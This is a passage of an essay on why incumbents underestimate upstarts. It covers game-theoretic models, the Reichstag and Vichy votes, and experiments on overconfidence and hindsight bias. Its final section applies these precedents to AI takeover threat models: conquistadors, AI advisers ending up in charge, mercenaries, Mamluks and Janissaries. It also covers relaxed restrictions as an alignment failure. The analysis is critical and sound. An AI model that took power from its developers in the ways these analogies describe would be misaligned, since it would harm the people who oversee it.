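Suppose *n* ministers would each gain *B* if someone stopped the leader, one resister is enough, and anyone who resists gives up *C*, which is less than *B*. A sole minister would always resist, but a minister with colleagues would rather someone else did it. Diekmann looked for an equilibrium in which all ministers behave alike and none could do better by behaving differently. Let *q* be the probability that a minister holds back.

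- A minister who resists gets *B* − *C* for certain.
- A minister who holds back gets *B* unless all the others hold back too, which is worth *B*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average.

If one of these were larger, every minister would choose it, and the behaviour would no longer be an equilibrium. So the two must be equal, which gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *C*/*B*, or *q* = (*C*/*B*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that nobody resists is *q*^*n*, or

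(*C*/*B*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If resisting costs half of what each minister would gain, *C*/*B* is 0.5, with these results:

| Number of ministers | Chance that a given minister resists | Chance that nobody resists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Ten ministers who all see the danger are less likely to stop the leader than two ministers who see it. As the group grows, the chance that nobody resists rises towards 50%.

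Giving the ministers a second chance to resist does not make resistance more likely, as long as waiting does them no harm. A minister who waits the first time gets the full benefit if a colleague acts, and otherwise can still resist the second time on the same terms. Waiting is never worse than acting and often better, so in this kind of equilibrium all of them wait the first time, and the chance that nobody ever resists is still 46%. Incumbents who could remove an upstart at 20 or at 40 would likewise let the first opportunity pass.

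The result depends heavily on how much each actor would lose by resisting. If that loss were only a tenth of the benefit, the chance that none of the ten would act would be about 8%. The dilemma disappears if everyone knows whose job it is to act. Only Hindenburg could dismiss a chancellor, so free riding cannot explain why he kept Hitler in office. It fits much better with the Russian groups that each left the fighting to somebody else in October 1917. The evidence from coup attempts is compatible with free riding, but also with distrust between armies and parties.

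### Choosing a weak partner

Incumbents who foresee these difficulties may look for a partner too weak to threaten them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a version of this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, an able minister serves the ruler better but is also better at judging when betrayal would succeed.

Suppose a ruler survives outside threats 70% of the time with a mediocre minister and 90% of the time with an able one. Betraying the ruler would succeed in 30% of situations and get the minister killed in the rest. A mediocre minister can't tell which situation they are in and stays loyal because the odds are poor, while an able minister can tell and betrays the ruler whenever it would succeed. The ruler therefore survives only 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9) with the able minister, so the mediocre one is the better choice. Egorov and Sonin find that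 weak and vulnerable rulers have the most reason to choose a mediocre minister.

Incumbents who look for a weak candidate may choose the one they have most underestimated. If five candidates all have a true strength of 50, and the incumbents' estimates are right on average but vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the lowest estimate will average about 38. The incumbents will then choose someone who looks like a 38 but is a 50. A careful incumbent could allow for this by assuming that the least impressive candidate is stronger than he looks. Sadat's colleagues do not seem to have done so when they settled on him as a stopgap.

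*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) examines which partnerships last. It assumes that any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate the rest, and that its members consider what would happen afterwards. Two unequal partners are never safe together, because the stronger would eliminate the weaker, but three can be safe if none is stronger than the other two combined.

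In a simple example, four politicians, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. D is the strongest, but A, B and C have a combined strength of 12 and can eliminate D. They can also trust one another afterwards. A and B could remove C, but B would then remove A, so A refuses. The same applies to every other pair. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin combined against Trotsky in much this way, and Trotsky's fame probably made his position worse.

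The strengths in this model are fixed, but if C grew from 5 to 8, C would outweigh A and B together and could remove both. A could have helped B remove C earlier, but B would then have removed A. A loses either way, and protecting C at least delays the loss. This reasoning fits Trotsky's defeat better than it fits Stalin's partners, because Zinoviev and Kamenev stayed allied with each other and had less reason to fear what would follow Stalin's removal.

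Leaders can also hide their growing power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik identifies two basic problems of dictatorship: sharing power within the elite and controlling everyone else. In his model of power-sharing, a leader may secretly try to take more than his agreed share. His allies see only imperfect signs of this, and their only real sanction is a coup, which may fail.

Suppose that one leader in five is secretly gathering power. An ominous sign, such as the unexplained dismissal of a general, appears in 80% of these cases and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 leaders, 16 of the 20 guilty ones will show the sign, and so will 16 of the 80 innocent ones. Allies who accuse a leader after seeing the sign therefore have an even chance of being right. A second, independent sign would raise the chance to 80%, but by then the leader may have gained more power. Since about half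 of all coups fail, waiting for the second sign can be reasonable. In Svolik's model, a leader who keeps gaining power this way without being removed eventually becomes so strong that his allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

Real incumbents may not have reasoned like the ones in these models. In the best-studied cases, some seem to have been thinking mostly about other incumbents.

### Two parliaments that gave up their powers

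Ermakoff developed his theory from two votes, the Reichstag's on the Enabling Act in March 1933 and the French National Assembly's on 10 July 1940. The French assembly, meeting in Vichy, gave Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, full powers to draw up a new constitution. Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940* puts the vote at 570 to 80, with 20 abstentions, though other counts differ by a vote or so.

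Ermakoff calls such votes collective abdications. *Non-action in times of catastrophe*, a review of his book, quotes a passage describing abdication as "surrender that legitimizes one's surrender", which goes further than an ordinary defeat. Both assemblies could have blocked the change, and then either the old constitution would have stayed in force or the challenger would have tried to seize power illegally. Ermakoff thinks the participants' own words and votes show that a calculation about the upstart is not enough to explain the result, even though the assemblies faced something much like the choice between two dangers. He rejects coercion, miscalculation and ideology as sufficient explanations for both Vichy and Berlin.

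Ermakoff compared the votes of members from occupied and unoccupied districts and did not find that coercion could account for the result at Vichy, even though Germany had just beaten France in six weeks and occupied the northern half of the country. Lacroix and colleagues note that neither the defeat nor the armistice required a change of regime, and that France could have appointed a caretaker government.

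Miscalculation is hard to defend as an explanation because the organiser of the vote, Pétain's deputy Pierre Laval, hid so little. He announced at meetings an alignment with the totalitarian states. On 8 July the newspaper *Le Matin* told its readers that the act would be a real revolution in French history. Politika's essay adds that self-deception is generally harder when people know how much is at stake, because they look for information, and when they must vote in public, because they know they will have to answer for it.

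Some members may still have made a narrower mistake about control. The act promised that the nation would ratify the new constitution, and they may have taken this as a safeguard, but Pétain never put a constitution to the nation. Deputies who knew that Laval wanted a dictatorship could not tell from that how far Pétain, an 84-year-old marshal with a reputation for humanity, would go along with it.

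Ideology explains the vote even less. The 1936 election had given the lower house a left-wing majority, and only 18 members signed a declaration in favour of a "new authoritarian order". Some who voted for the act left the chamber in tears.

Ermakoff's own explanation begins with how little the members knew about one another. Of the 847 members in 1940, fewer than 300 had reached Vichy by 8 July. They received the draft bill on the 9th, the day before the vote. The parties, which would normally have told members what their colleagues intended, had collapsed. Senator Jean-Marie Froget wrote to his daughter that day that there was no party any more. Most members did not want to stand out, and had to guess what the others intended.

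Ermakoff describes three ways a group in this position can settle on a course. In sequential alignment, members follow those who have already committed themselves. Members can also rely on local knowledge, asking the colleagues around them what they plan to do. If they can do neither, they may align tacitly, each guessing how a public event has affected the others. Ermakoff examined 223 testimonies about the two votes and recorded, among other things, how often they mentioned a prominent colleague's public stand.

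The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the logic of the sequential kind in 1978. Suppose ten deputies would all like to vote no. The first will do so alone, the second needs to see one colleague do it, the third needs to see two, and so on, so all ten vote no. If the second deputy needs to see two colleagues instead of one, the first votes no and nobody follows. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, but an observer who saw only the result would probably think that nine of the second ten had favoured the bill.

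*Non-action in times of catastrophe* compares this to an assurance game, in which people will join an action if they are confident that enough others will. Learning that colleagues will resist gives a deputy more reason to resist in an assurance game, but less in a volunteer's dilemma, where he can free-ride on their resistance. Kaas's remark that no one could bear the responsibility of an isolated vote fits the assurance game. He was afraid of being alone, and showed no sign of hoping that others would defeat the bill for him.

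### Evidence from the eighty, and the critics

Lacroix and colleagues studied the 80 members who voted no at Vichy, whereas most accounts focus on why so many voted yes. They used the official record of each member's vote and biographies of members' families. Opposition was more common among members of "pro-democratic dynasties", those whose family's first office-holder had opposed an earlier autocracy or supported the democratic regime of the day. They estimated the gap at between 9.6 and 15.1 percentage points, which is large given that only 12% of all voters opposed the act. Party membership and service under Pétain in the First World War did not explain it.

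The opposition from these families came mainly from members with less experience in parliament and stronger ties outside it. In a summary for VoxEU (2020), the researchers say these members could better resist pressure to conform. This supports Ermakoff, because people who cared less about their colleagues should have been less inclined to follow them. But it also shows that convictions mattered, at least for the minority who stood out. The researchers accept that years in parliament may instead have worn away the values members had learned at home, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

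Three scholars commented on the book in *Social Science History*, and Ermakoff replied in *Motives and Alignments* (2010). Ari Adut argued that many members in July 1940 expected retaliation if they voted no, and that opportunism was a more important motive than Ermakoff allowed. Adut's point about opportunism is fair, because Laval was handing out influence in a new regime. The voting record doesn't show whether a member voted yes to help his career or because he feared standing alone.

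Ermakoff answers arguments from coercion by claiming that the effect of threats depends on how people interpret their situation, and especially on whether they think their peers interpret it the same way. His main evidence is the Social Democrats' "no" vote, which shows that threats alone were not enough, but not that the Centre would have given in without them.

It is harder to explain which way a group will go. One of the comments is titled *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010), and Ermakoff lists the indeterminacy of the process among the issues his critics raised. A wish to vote with one's colleagues explains why a party is nearly unanimous, but it could as easily produce a unanimous no, and the Social Democrats all voted no. Ermakoff accepts that a group under threat may resist, give in or fall apart, and he looks for the explanation in what prominent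 members say when others hesitate.

His clearest example is the night of 4 August 1789, when nobles in the French National Assembly gave up their feudal privileges in a few hours. Gustave Le Bon and Émile Durkheim attributed this to collective emotion, as the sociologist Randall Collins has more recently. In a reply to Collins, and again in the Politika essay, Ermakoff points to the order of events. The first attacks on feudal abuses angered the nobles. After a moment of uncertainty, the duc de Châtelet, himself a noble, announced that he was giving up his own rights. The enthusiasm came only after that, so it cannot have started the process.

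At Vichy the parties were gone, so no party leader could have done for the opponents what Châtelet did for the reformers. Laval had supporters in the assembly and a bill ready. The VoxEU summary describes his manoeuvres as a focal point on which undecided members could coordinate. The German army and the Nazi squads probably helped lead members to expect that everyone else would vote yes. Coercion may therefore have influenced members, including some who were not personally afraid, by changing how they expected others to vote.

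## Experiments on judging rivals and one's own control

The incumbents in the formal models had to estimate how long they could control an upstart and how strong it would become. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people make estimates like these, mostly with students or paid volunteers playing for small sums. Some of the best-known effects shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people.

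### Control over chance

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would have this illusion when a game of chance had features typical of games of skill, such as choice, competition or involvement.

In the first of Langer's six studies in *Illusion of control*, people bet against an opponent on who would cut the higher card. The opponent was working for Langer and acted either confident or nervous. People bet almost 50% more against the nervous one. Of the six studies, this is the closest to an incumbent sizing up an upstart, because the players treated a rival's manner as a sign of weakness even though the game was decided by chance.

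Langer's second study became much more famous. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes how 53 office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players. 27 chose their own ticket and 26 were handed one. When Langer offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In the sixth study, some people learned their three ticket numbers over several days and others all at once. Langer then offered to exchange each ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

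A high asking price doesn't prove that people thought they were more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (2021) that people who chose their card may have liked the player on it, or dreaded selling a ticket that then won.

The result was also hard to repeat. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts that Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported four failed attempts in 1995 to replicate Langer and a related study. Yet a later meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, found a fairly large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations across all the supposed triggers. That average may be inflated, because journals have tended to prefer positive results and a meta-analysis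 can include only the studies researchers find.

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first nine, people who chose their own dice numbers, roulette colours or chocolates expected no better results than people who received them at random. The tenth showed that the method could detect a real difference. When some numbers had better odds, people who could choose bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for the others, but both groups bet 18 cents when all the numbers had the same odds.

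When the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes and asked for exact probabilities, people who chose their box did rate its chances higher than people who could not choose. With three boxes, the estimates were 36% and 32%. The difference arose because a minority of people believed from the start that one box was luckier and took it if they could choose, not because choosing itself raised their estimates.

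Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. The table gives the share who rated the three boxes unequally, although the researchers had told them the chances were equal.

| When people gave their estimates | 2021 experiment (598 people) | 2024 repeat (3,064 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had a box | 24% | 20.7% |
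| After receiving a box at random | 36% | 22.2% |
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22.0% |

Choosing made no difference in the larger study. People with more symptoms of problem gambling and people who believed in fate or horoscopes were more likely to rate the boxes unequally.

Clark and Wohl reply that choice was only one of Langer's triggers, and that real lottery players pick birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. They thereby defend the claim that people hold magical beliefs but give up the claim that choosing a number creates them.

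The effect of early success has held up better. In another 1975 study, Langer and Jane Roth asked students to predict coin tosses and rigged the results so that everyone was right equally often, but some had most of their successes at the start. Those students rated their own ability higher. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful online repeat from 2022 with a smaller effect than expected, and a second repeat with mixed results. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* also reports that past success raised people's expectations even for ordinary coin tosses. The effect may apply to incumbents, who have usually had much early success.

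None of these games closely resembles a containment plan, because the players had no control, whereas Hindenburg could dismiss a chancellor and Kerensky commanded some troops. In another post, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins notes that such experiments can reveal only overestimates of control, since nobody can believe they have less than none.

*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) reports three studies in which people who had a great deal of control underestimated it. If that is right, people's estimates of their control are too moderate rather than too high. Kerensky would then have overrated the little control he had, and Victor Emmanuel would have underrated his much greater control. Both cases fit, but they are weak evidence because it is easy to find two that do. The studies also need to be repeated independently. Harvard revoked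 Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

### Feeling powerful

In 2009, Nathanael Fast and colleagues tested whether power produces the illusion of control. In one experiment, a small group of students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, a time when somebody had power over them, or something neutral. The researchers then offered a reward for predicting the roll of a die and let each student choose who would roll it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll it themselves, compared with fewer than 70% of the others. In further experiments, people who felt powerful claimed more influence over matters as remote as the national economy.

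Students lose nothing by rolling the die themselves, so they might do it for fun without believing that it helps. The claims about the economy are better evidence of belief, though people lose nothing by making them either.

Related experiments on feelings of power have not replicated well. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, found no evidence that feeling powerful makes people worse at taking another person's perspective, according to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. Burgmer and Englich (2012) reported that feeling powerful improved people's performance at golf and darts, with effects of 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested 603 people and found an effect of 0.09, which could easily be zero.

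Lammers and colleagues partly defend the recall exercise. They found that recalling power affected people's confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour more when the memory came to mind easily, so the exercise may work in one population and fail in another. The failures concern a different outcome from Fast's, so they don't refute that result, but they do make it unwise to rely on a few small experiments of the same kind. Remembering power for five minutes is also a much weaker experience than holding office for years among subordinates who have reasons to agree with you.

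### Underrating the competition

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied rivals more directly, in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Their players, mostly male students, each had $10 and decided in every round whether to enter a market with room for a stated number of firms, *c*. The top *c* entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If *E* players entered, and *E* was at least *c*, their combined profit was therefore

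50 − 10(*E* − *c*) dollars.

With room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group and ten would lose $10 in total. The experimenters ranked the entrants at random in half of the rounds and by skill in the other half, using puzzles or a quiz on sport and current events to measure skill. The players did not learn their ranks until the end.

In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, more players entered the market when skill decided their ranking than when chance did. Each player also predicted how many would enter, which showed whether they underestimated the number of rivals or overestimated their own skill. Players mostly expected many others to enter, and entered anyway because they thought they would do better.

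The effect was strongest in sessions where participants had learned from the invitation that skill would affect their pay. People who thought they were good at quizzes signed up, and they seem to have overlooked that everyone else had signed up for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this *reference group neglect*.

In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the game in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. They found only very weak evidence of lower profits in the skill rounds. Announcing the contest in advance reduced entry instead of raising it, because the women who signed up did worse than the men on the quiz and sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, players added numbers instead of taking a quiz, and neither effect appeared. The original result may hold mainly for men or for certain tasks, or it may have been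 partly luck.

Players may also enter because they enjoy betting on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* estimates that such motives, including the wish to say something flattering about oneself, account for at least 68% of what researchers would normally measure as overconfidence. A politician who insists on personally managing a dangerous ally may likewise value being in charge, whether or not they expect to succeed.

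In 2007, Don Moore, John Oesch and Charlene Zietsma compared how three groups explained their decisions: founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided not to, and players in an entry game. All three groups talked mainly about their own competence or lack of it, and relatively little about the competition. In the experiment, according to Collins's summary in *Overconfidence*, too many people entered when the industry looked easy and too few when it looked hard.

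In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to people knowing little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose everyone expects to get about 5 out of 10 on an unfamiliar quiz. If the quiz turns out to be easy and everyone gets 9, a player might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others. She underestimates her score but still thinks she did better than average. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score but thinks she did worse than average.

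On this account, incumbents should be most complacent about rivals at the tasks they themselves find easiest. Giolitti fits this only partly. He had managed parliaments for decades, but the Fascists' main strength lay outside parliament.

The players in entry games also resemble upstarts more than incumbents. If newcomers overrate themselves and overlook one another, that may help explain why most new disk drive makers failed.

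### Knowing how it ended

Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments are relevant to how people judge incumbents in hindsight. He gave students in Israel a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. Students told that the war ended in stalemate also rated that outcome as more likely than students who did not know the result.

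Students who knew the outcome might reasonably have used it to infer facts that the passage left out. In a further experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still could not ignore it. They also rated facts that pointed towards the reported outcome as more relevant. Historians who know how events turned out come to notice a single warning in a large file in roughly the same way.

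Psychologists now call this *hindsight bias*, and later studies have supported it much better than the effect of choice on control. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In 2021 Jieying Chen and colleagues reported a successful preregistered replication of Fischhoff's work.

A shift as large as the one in Fischhoff's first experiment can make a sensible gamble look foolish. Suppose a government faces a 40% chance of ruin if it keeps an upstart out, and correctly puts the chance at 34% if it lets the upstart in. Letting the upstart in is the better choice. If it ends badly, a historian who now puts the risk of letting the upstart in at 57% will conclude that the ministers should have known better.

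People judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, students read about a surgeon's decision to operate, with the risk stated, and rated the decision worse if the patient had died.

Calling an incumbent a fool therefore requires documents from before the outcome, as in the test for misjudgment set out at the start, and not just a feeling that the disaster was obvious. Allowing for hindsight bias doesn't excuse Papen, who knew about the planned enabling act before Hitler took office. It does more to excuse Blockbuster's executives, who turned down Netflix when it was making heavy losses.

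### From students to ministers

Small stakes could distort these results in either direction. Klusowski and colleagues deliberately kept their prizes small because earlier work had found the illusion of control more readily with bets of 50 cents than with bets of $5. If the illusion kept weakening as stakes rose, ministers would be less prone to it than students, but nobody can confidently apply results from $5 bets to decisions that determine a government's fate. Ministers also have advisers and time to think, but they may bring a dangerous partner into government only once, while laboratory players often get quick, clear results to learn from.

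People in high office also differ from students because they have won a long series of contests to get there, some of them partly by luck. The experiments on early success suggest that this would inflate their confidence.

Studies of real elites mostly agree with the laboratory results, though they measure different things. In a 2003 study, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues tested 107 traders at London investment banks. The traders pressed keys to try to raise a moving line on a screen, but the keys had no effect. Those who thought they had done well tended to earn less and get worse ratings from their managers. This is only a correlation, but it comes from professionals who handle large sums.

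Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from senior finance executives in the United States. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true return, but the return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept options in their own company long after it would have been prudent to cash them in. They found that these executives' investment plans depended more heavily on how much cash the company had.

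Expertise doesn't remove hindsight bias. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found it in a study of 167 American magistrate judges, whose work often requires them to decide what someone should have foreseen.

Evidence about politicians is scarcer. In a study published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The legislators were more inclined than the citizens to stay with an existing policy and to put more money into a failing one. The problems did not involve upstarts, but a politician with those tendencies would be slow to abandon a containment plan that had begun to fail.

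## The argument from these precedents to advanced AI

Several writers have used history of this kind to argue that the people who build and regulate artificial intelligence are too sure of staying in charge of it. Their argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Incumbents have often lost power to actors who began with far fewer resources.
2. They lost it because they misjudged the upstart's capability or their own control.
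3. AI developers and governments are now placed as those incumbents were.
4. So their confidence that they will keep control deserves little weight.

If all three premises are true, assurances from AI's makers are poor evidence that it won't take power, though it doesn't follow that AI will.

Most of these writers fear a failure of *AI alignment*, which means making an AI system's aims match those its developers intend. (It has nothing to do with Ermakoff's collective alignment.)

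### Conquerors with small armies

In 2020 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo offered three conquerors as precedents. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with little knowledge of his opponents and had a tiny fraction of their resources.

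Kokotajlo thought better weapons explained only part of this. If Cortés had handed his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He attributed the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. An AI system might likewise need only a moderate advantage. He suggested imagining a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers end up in charge.

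Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, objected that disease was mainly responsible for the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that a society 10,000 times stronger than its attackers would still be 1,000 times stronger after disease removed 90% of its strength. Barnett replied that a country that has lost 90% of its people barely has a government, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading several long histories.

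Barnett's objection is stronger for Peru, where an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, Cortés had entered the capital and taken its ruler prisoner before smallpox reached the city. But he had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies at the final siege, so comparing the Aztecs with a few hundred Spaniards exaggerates the odds he overcame.

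Many of those allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards, then joined them against the Aztecs. They lost their independence but kept unusual privileges under Spanish rule. Their alliance looks more like a knowing gamble than a misjudgment.

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only the winners, arguing that the conquistadors had few failures. But Albuquerque did fail to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese from Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong, in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive.

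*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a more recent precedent for a sudden AI takeover, the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, though it acknowledges that humans carried out all of it. The coup gives little support to the first premise, because Chile's armed forces were not an upstart with few resources. It supports the second better, because President Salvador Allende had made Augusto Pinochet commander of the army less than three weeks earlier, believing him loyal.

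### Forces that turned on their employers

Companies build AI systems and put them to work, so the hired forces in Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* are a closer match for AI than Cortés, who came from outside. Miller argues that a ruler who hires a force stronger than his own guards depends on fragile incentives to keep it obedient. Once the force occupies the fortresses and the treasury, he is worse off than if he had never hired it.

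Miller later agreed with a reader that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defences. It already contains several unlabelled ones, because most of the ten forces it lists never replaced their employers.

| Hired force | What it did | Did it take its employer's place? |
|---|---|---|
| Carthage's mercenaries, 241 BC | Mutinied over pay and nearly took the city | No; Carthage defeated them |
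| Praetorian Guard, Rome | Murdered and installed emperors | No; Constantine disbanded it in 312 |
| Germanic warriors in Britain, fifth century | Revolted and seized much of the lowlands | Yes, by the traditional account |
| Mamluks, Egypt, 1250 | Killed the sultan's heir | Yes |
| Catalan Company, from 1303 | Devastated Byzantine provinces | Not in Byzantium, but it took Athens from a later employer |
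| Janissaries, Ottoman Empire | Killed or deposed several sultans | No; the sultan destroyed them in 1826 |
| Polish troops in Haiti, 1802–03 | Some joined the Haitians against France | No; the Haitians won |
| Microsoft, from 1980 | Licensed its system to IBM's rivals | It took over the personal computer standard |
| Wagner Group, Russia, 2023 | Marched on Moscow | No |
| Rapid Support Forces, Sudan, 2023 | Went to war with the army | Undecided when Miller wrote |

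That makes four at most, in a list Miller chose for the harm done. The other employers still suffered badly, but they regained control or at least kept their thrones. Carthage, for example, survived but lost Sardinia and Corsica to Rome while fighting its own troops. Anyone applying the list to AI has to ask whether developers would also get a chance to regain control.

### The slave soldiers who took Egypt

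The Mamluks are the closest precedent, because their owners tried to instill loyalty in them. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a half-joking essay on the parallel, calls the Mamluks "history's greatest crack at the alignment problem". "Mamluk" means "owned". From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, mostly Turks, converted them to Islam and trained them for ten to fifteen years. They then freed the young men and paid them with grants of land.

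Two rules were supposed to stop the soldiers from building their own power. A mamluk's sons were born free and Muslim, so they could not become mamluks, and his land went back to the state when he died.

The Ayyubids, the family of Saladin, ruled Egypt and the cities of Syria and fought one another constantly. According to the historian Yaacov Lev's *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (2023), the future sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought a large number of slave soldiers in 1230 while governing Egypt in his father's absence (1,000 according to one chronicler, 400 according to another). The mother of his half-brother wrote to warn the sultan that al-Salih meant to seize the country. The sultan arrested several of his son's men, tried to recover the money, removed him from the succession and sent him beyond the Euphrates. The family saw a danger in how an ambitious prince might use slave soldiers, but the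 letter was not about what the soldiers might do on their own.

Al-Salih also had reason to know that soldiers he had bought could be disloyal. When he lost Damascus to a relative in the late 1230s, an army of five or six thousand dispersed, and some of his mamluks deserted him along with his eunuchs and officials. So *al-Mamluk Takeover* goes too far in crediting the Mamluks with perfect obedience at the start. Al-Salih spent seven months in prison, became sultan of Egypt in 1240 after a coup there, and created a new mamluk regiment, the Bahriyya.

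The sultan died in November 1249 at al-Mansura, in the Nile delta, while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and the eunuch in charge of the Bahriyya hid his death and sent for his son Turanshah, who was living in what is now south-eastern Turkey. At this point the sultan's servants were upholding his dynasty. The Bahriyya then distinguished themselves against the French, and the Egyptians captured Louis. Turanshah, who had arrived in February, threatened to purge the senior mamluks, and on 3 May 1250 his father's mamluks killed him.

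It isn't clear that the Mamluks betrayed al-Salih, who had bought them. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (Mohamad El-Merheb, 2024) recounts that al-Salih despised Turanshah. Al-Salih reportedly told Husam al-Din, his deputy in Cairo, to keep the throne empty after his death, send for no Ayyubid, and let the caliph in Baghdad choose a ruler. The main source is Husam al-Din himself, through a chronicler who was his friend. Husam al-Din went on to serve the new regime, and it would have suited him to say that al-Salih had wanted no Ayyubid successor, so the story deserves the same suspicion as Farny's questionnaire.

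Even without it, al-Salih's mamluks served him until he died. Their training seems to have made them loyal to one owner and to each other, and none of that loyalty passed to his heir, Turanshah. It is unknown whether al-Salih expected it to. Turanshah more clearly misjudged his control over them, since he threatened the men who had just won the war even though he had no comparable force to protect him.

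The takeover was also slower and messier than the short version suggests. Lev describes the Bahriyya as a small corps that lacked cohesion and eventually dispersed, and asks how it came to figure so largely in the story. Shajar al-Durr ruled for about three months. The commander Aybak then married her and became sultan, with a six-year-old Ayyubid as nominal ruler for a while. The leader of the Bahriyya was killed in 1254 while trying to gain power. In 1257 Shajar al-Durr had Aybak murdered and was killed for it. Aybak's mamluk Qutuz took over and defeated the Mongols in 1260. Baybars, who had once been imprisoned with al-Salih, then conspired against Qutuz and took the throne.

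El-Merheb attributes much of the Mamluks' success to the crusade, which repeatedly let them appear as Egypt's protectors. Within six months, a foreign army was in the country, the sultan had died and his heir was unpopular. Developers might take some comfort from how much had to go wrong for the Mamluks to take power. But the Ayyubids came to depend most on their soldiers in an emergency, which is also when a government would find it hardest to switch off an AI system that was running its defences.

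Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517, by most accounts well. *al-Mamluk Takeover* quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who believed that God had sent them to rescue Islam, and suggests that their overthrow of the Ayyubids was an alignment failure that turned out to be a blessing. Many people outside the Ayyubid dynasty did benefit. But the Mamluks had a reason to look after Egyptian peasants and merchants, because they lived on what those people produced. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would not have that reason to look after anyone.

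### The Janissaries and Wagner

The Ottoman sultans used a similar method for much longer. From the late fourteenth century they took Christian boys from the Balkans, converted them and raised them as an infantry corps, the Janissaries, with no families or estates to distract them. This worked very well for generations, but as the rules loosened, Janissaries married, went into trade in Istanbul and got their sons into the corps, which became an armed interest group. They killed Osman II in 1622 after he planned to replace them, and helped overthrow Selim III in 1807 because he was building a modern army.

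Mahmud II, who came to the throne the next year, waited until 1826. By then he had put his own men in command of the Janissary corps, strengthened the artillery and won over the religious scholars. When the Janissaries rebelled against his new army that June, his guns shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps.

Over some 450 years the Janissaries installed and deposed sultans but never replaced the dynasty, which outlived them by almost a century. Miller thinks the safeguards caused the trouble by making the men depend only on the corps. The order of events suggests instead that the trouble came from the sultans no longer enforcing the safeguards. That is not much more reassuring, because a company may test and restrict a new AI system carefully and then relax the restrictions one at a time because customers find them a nuisance.

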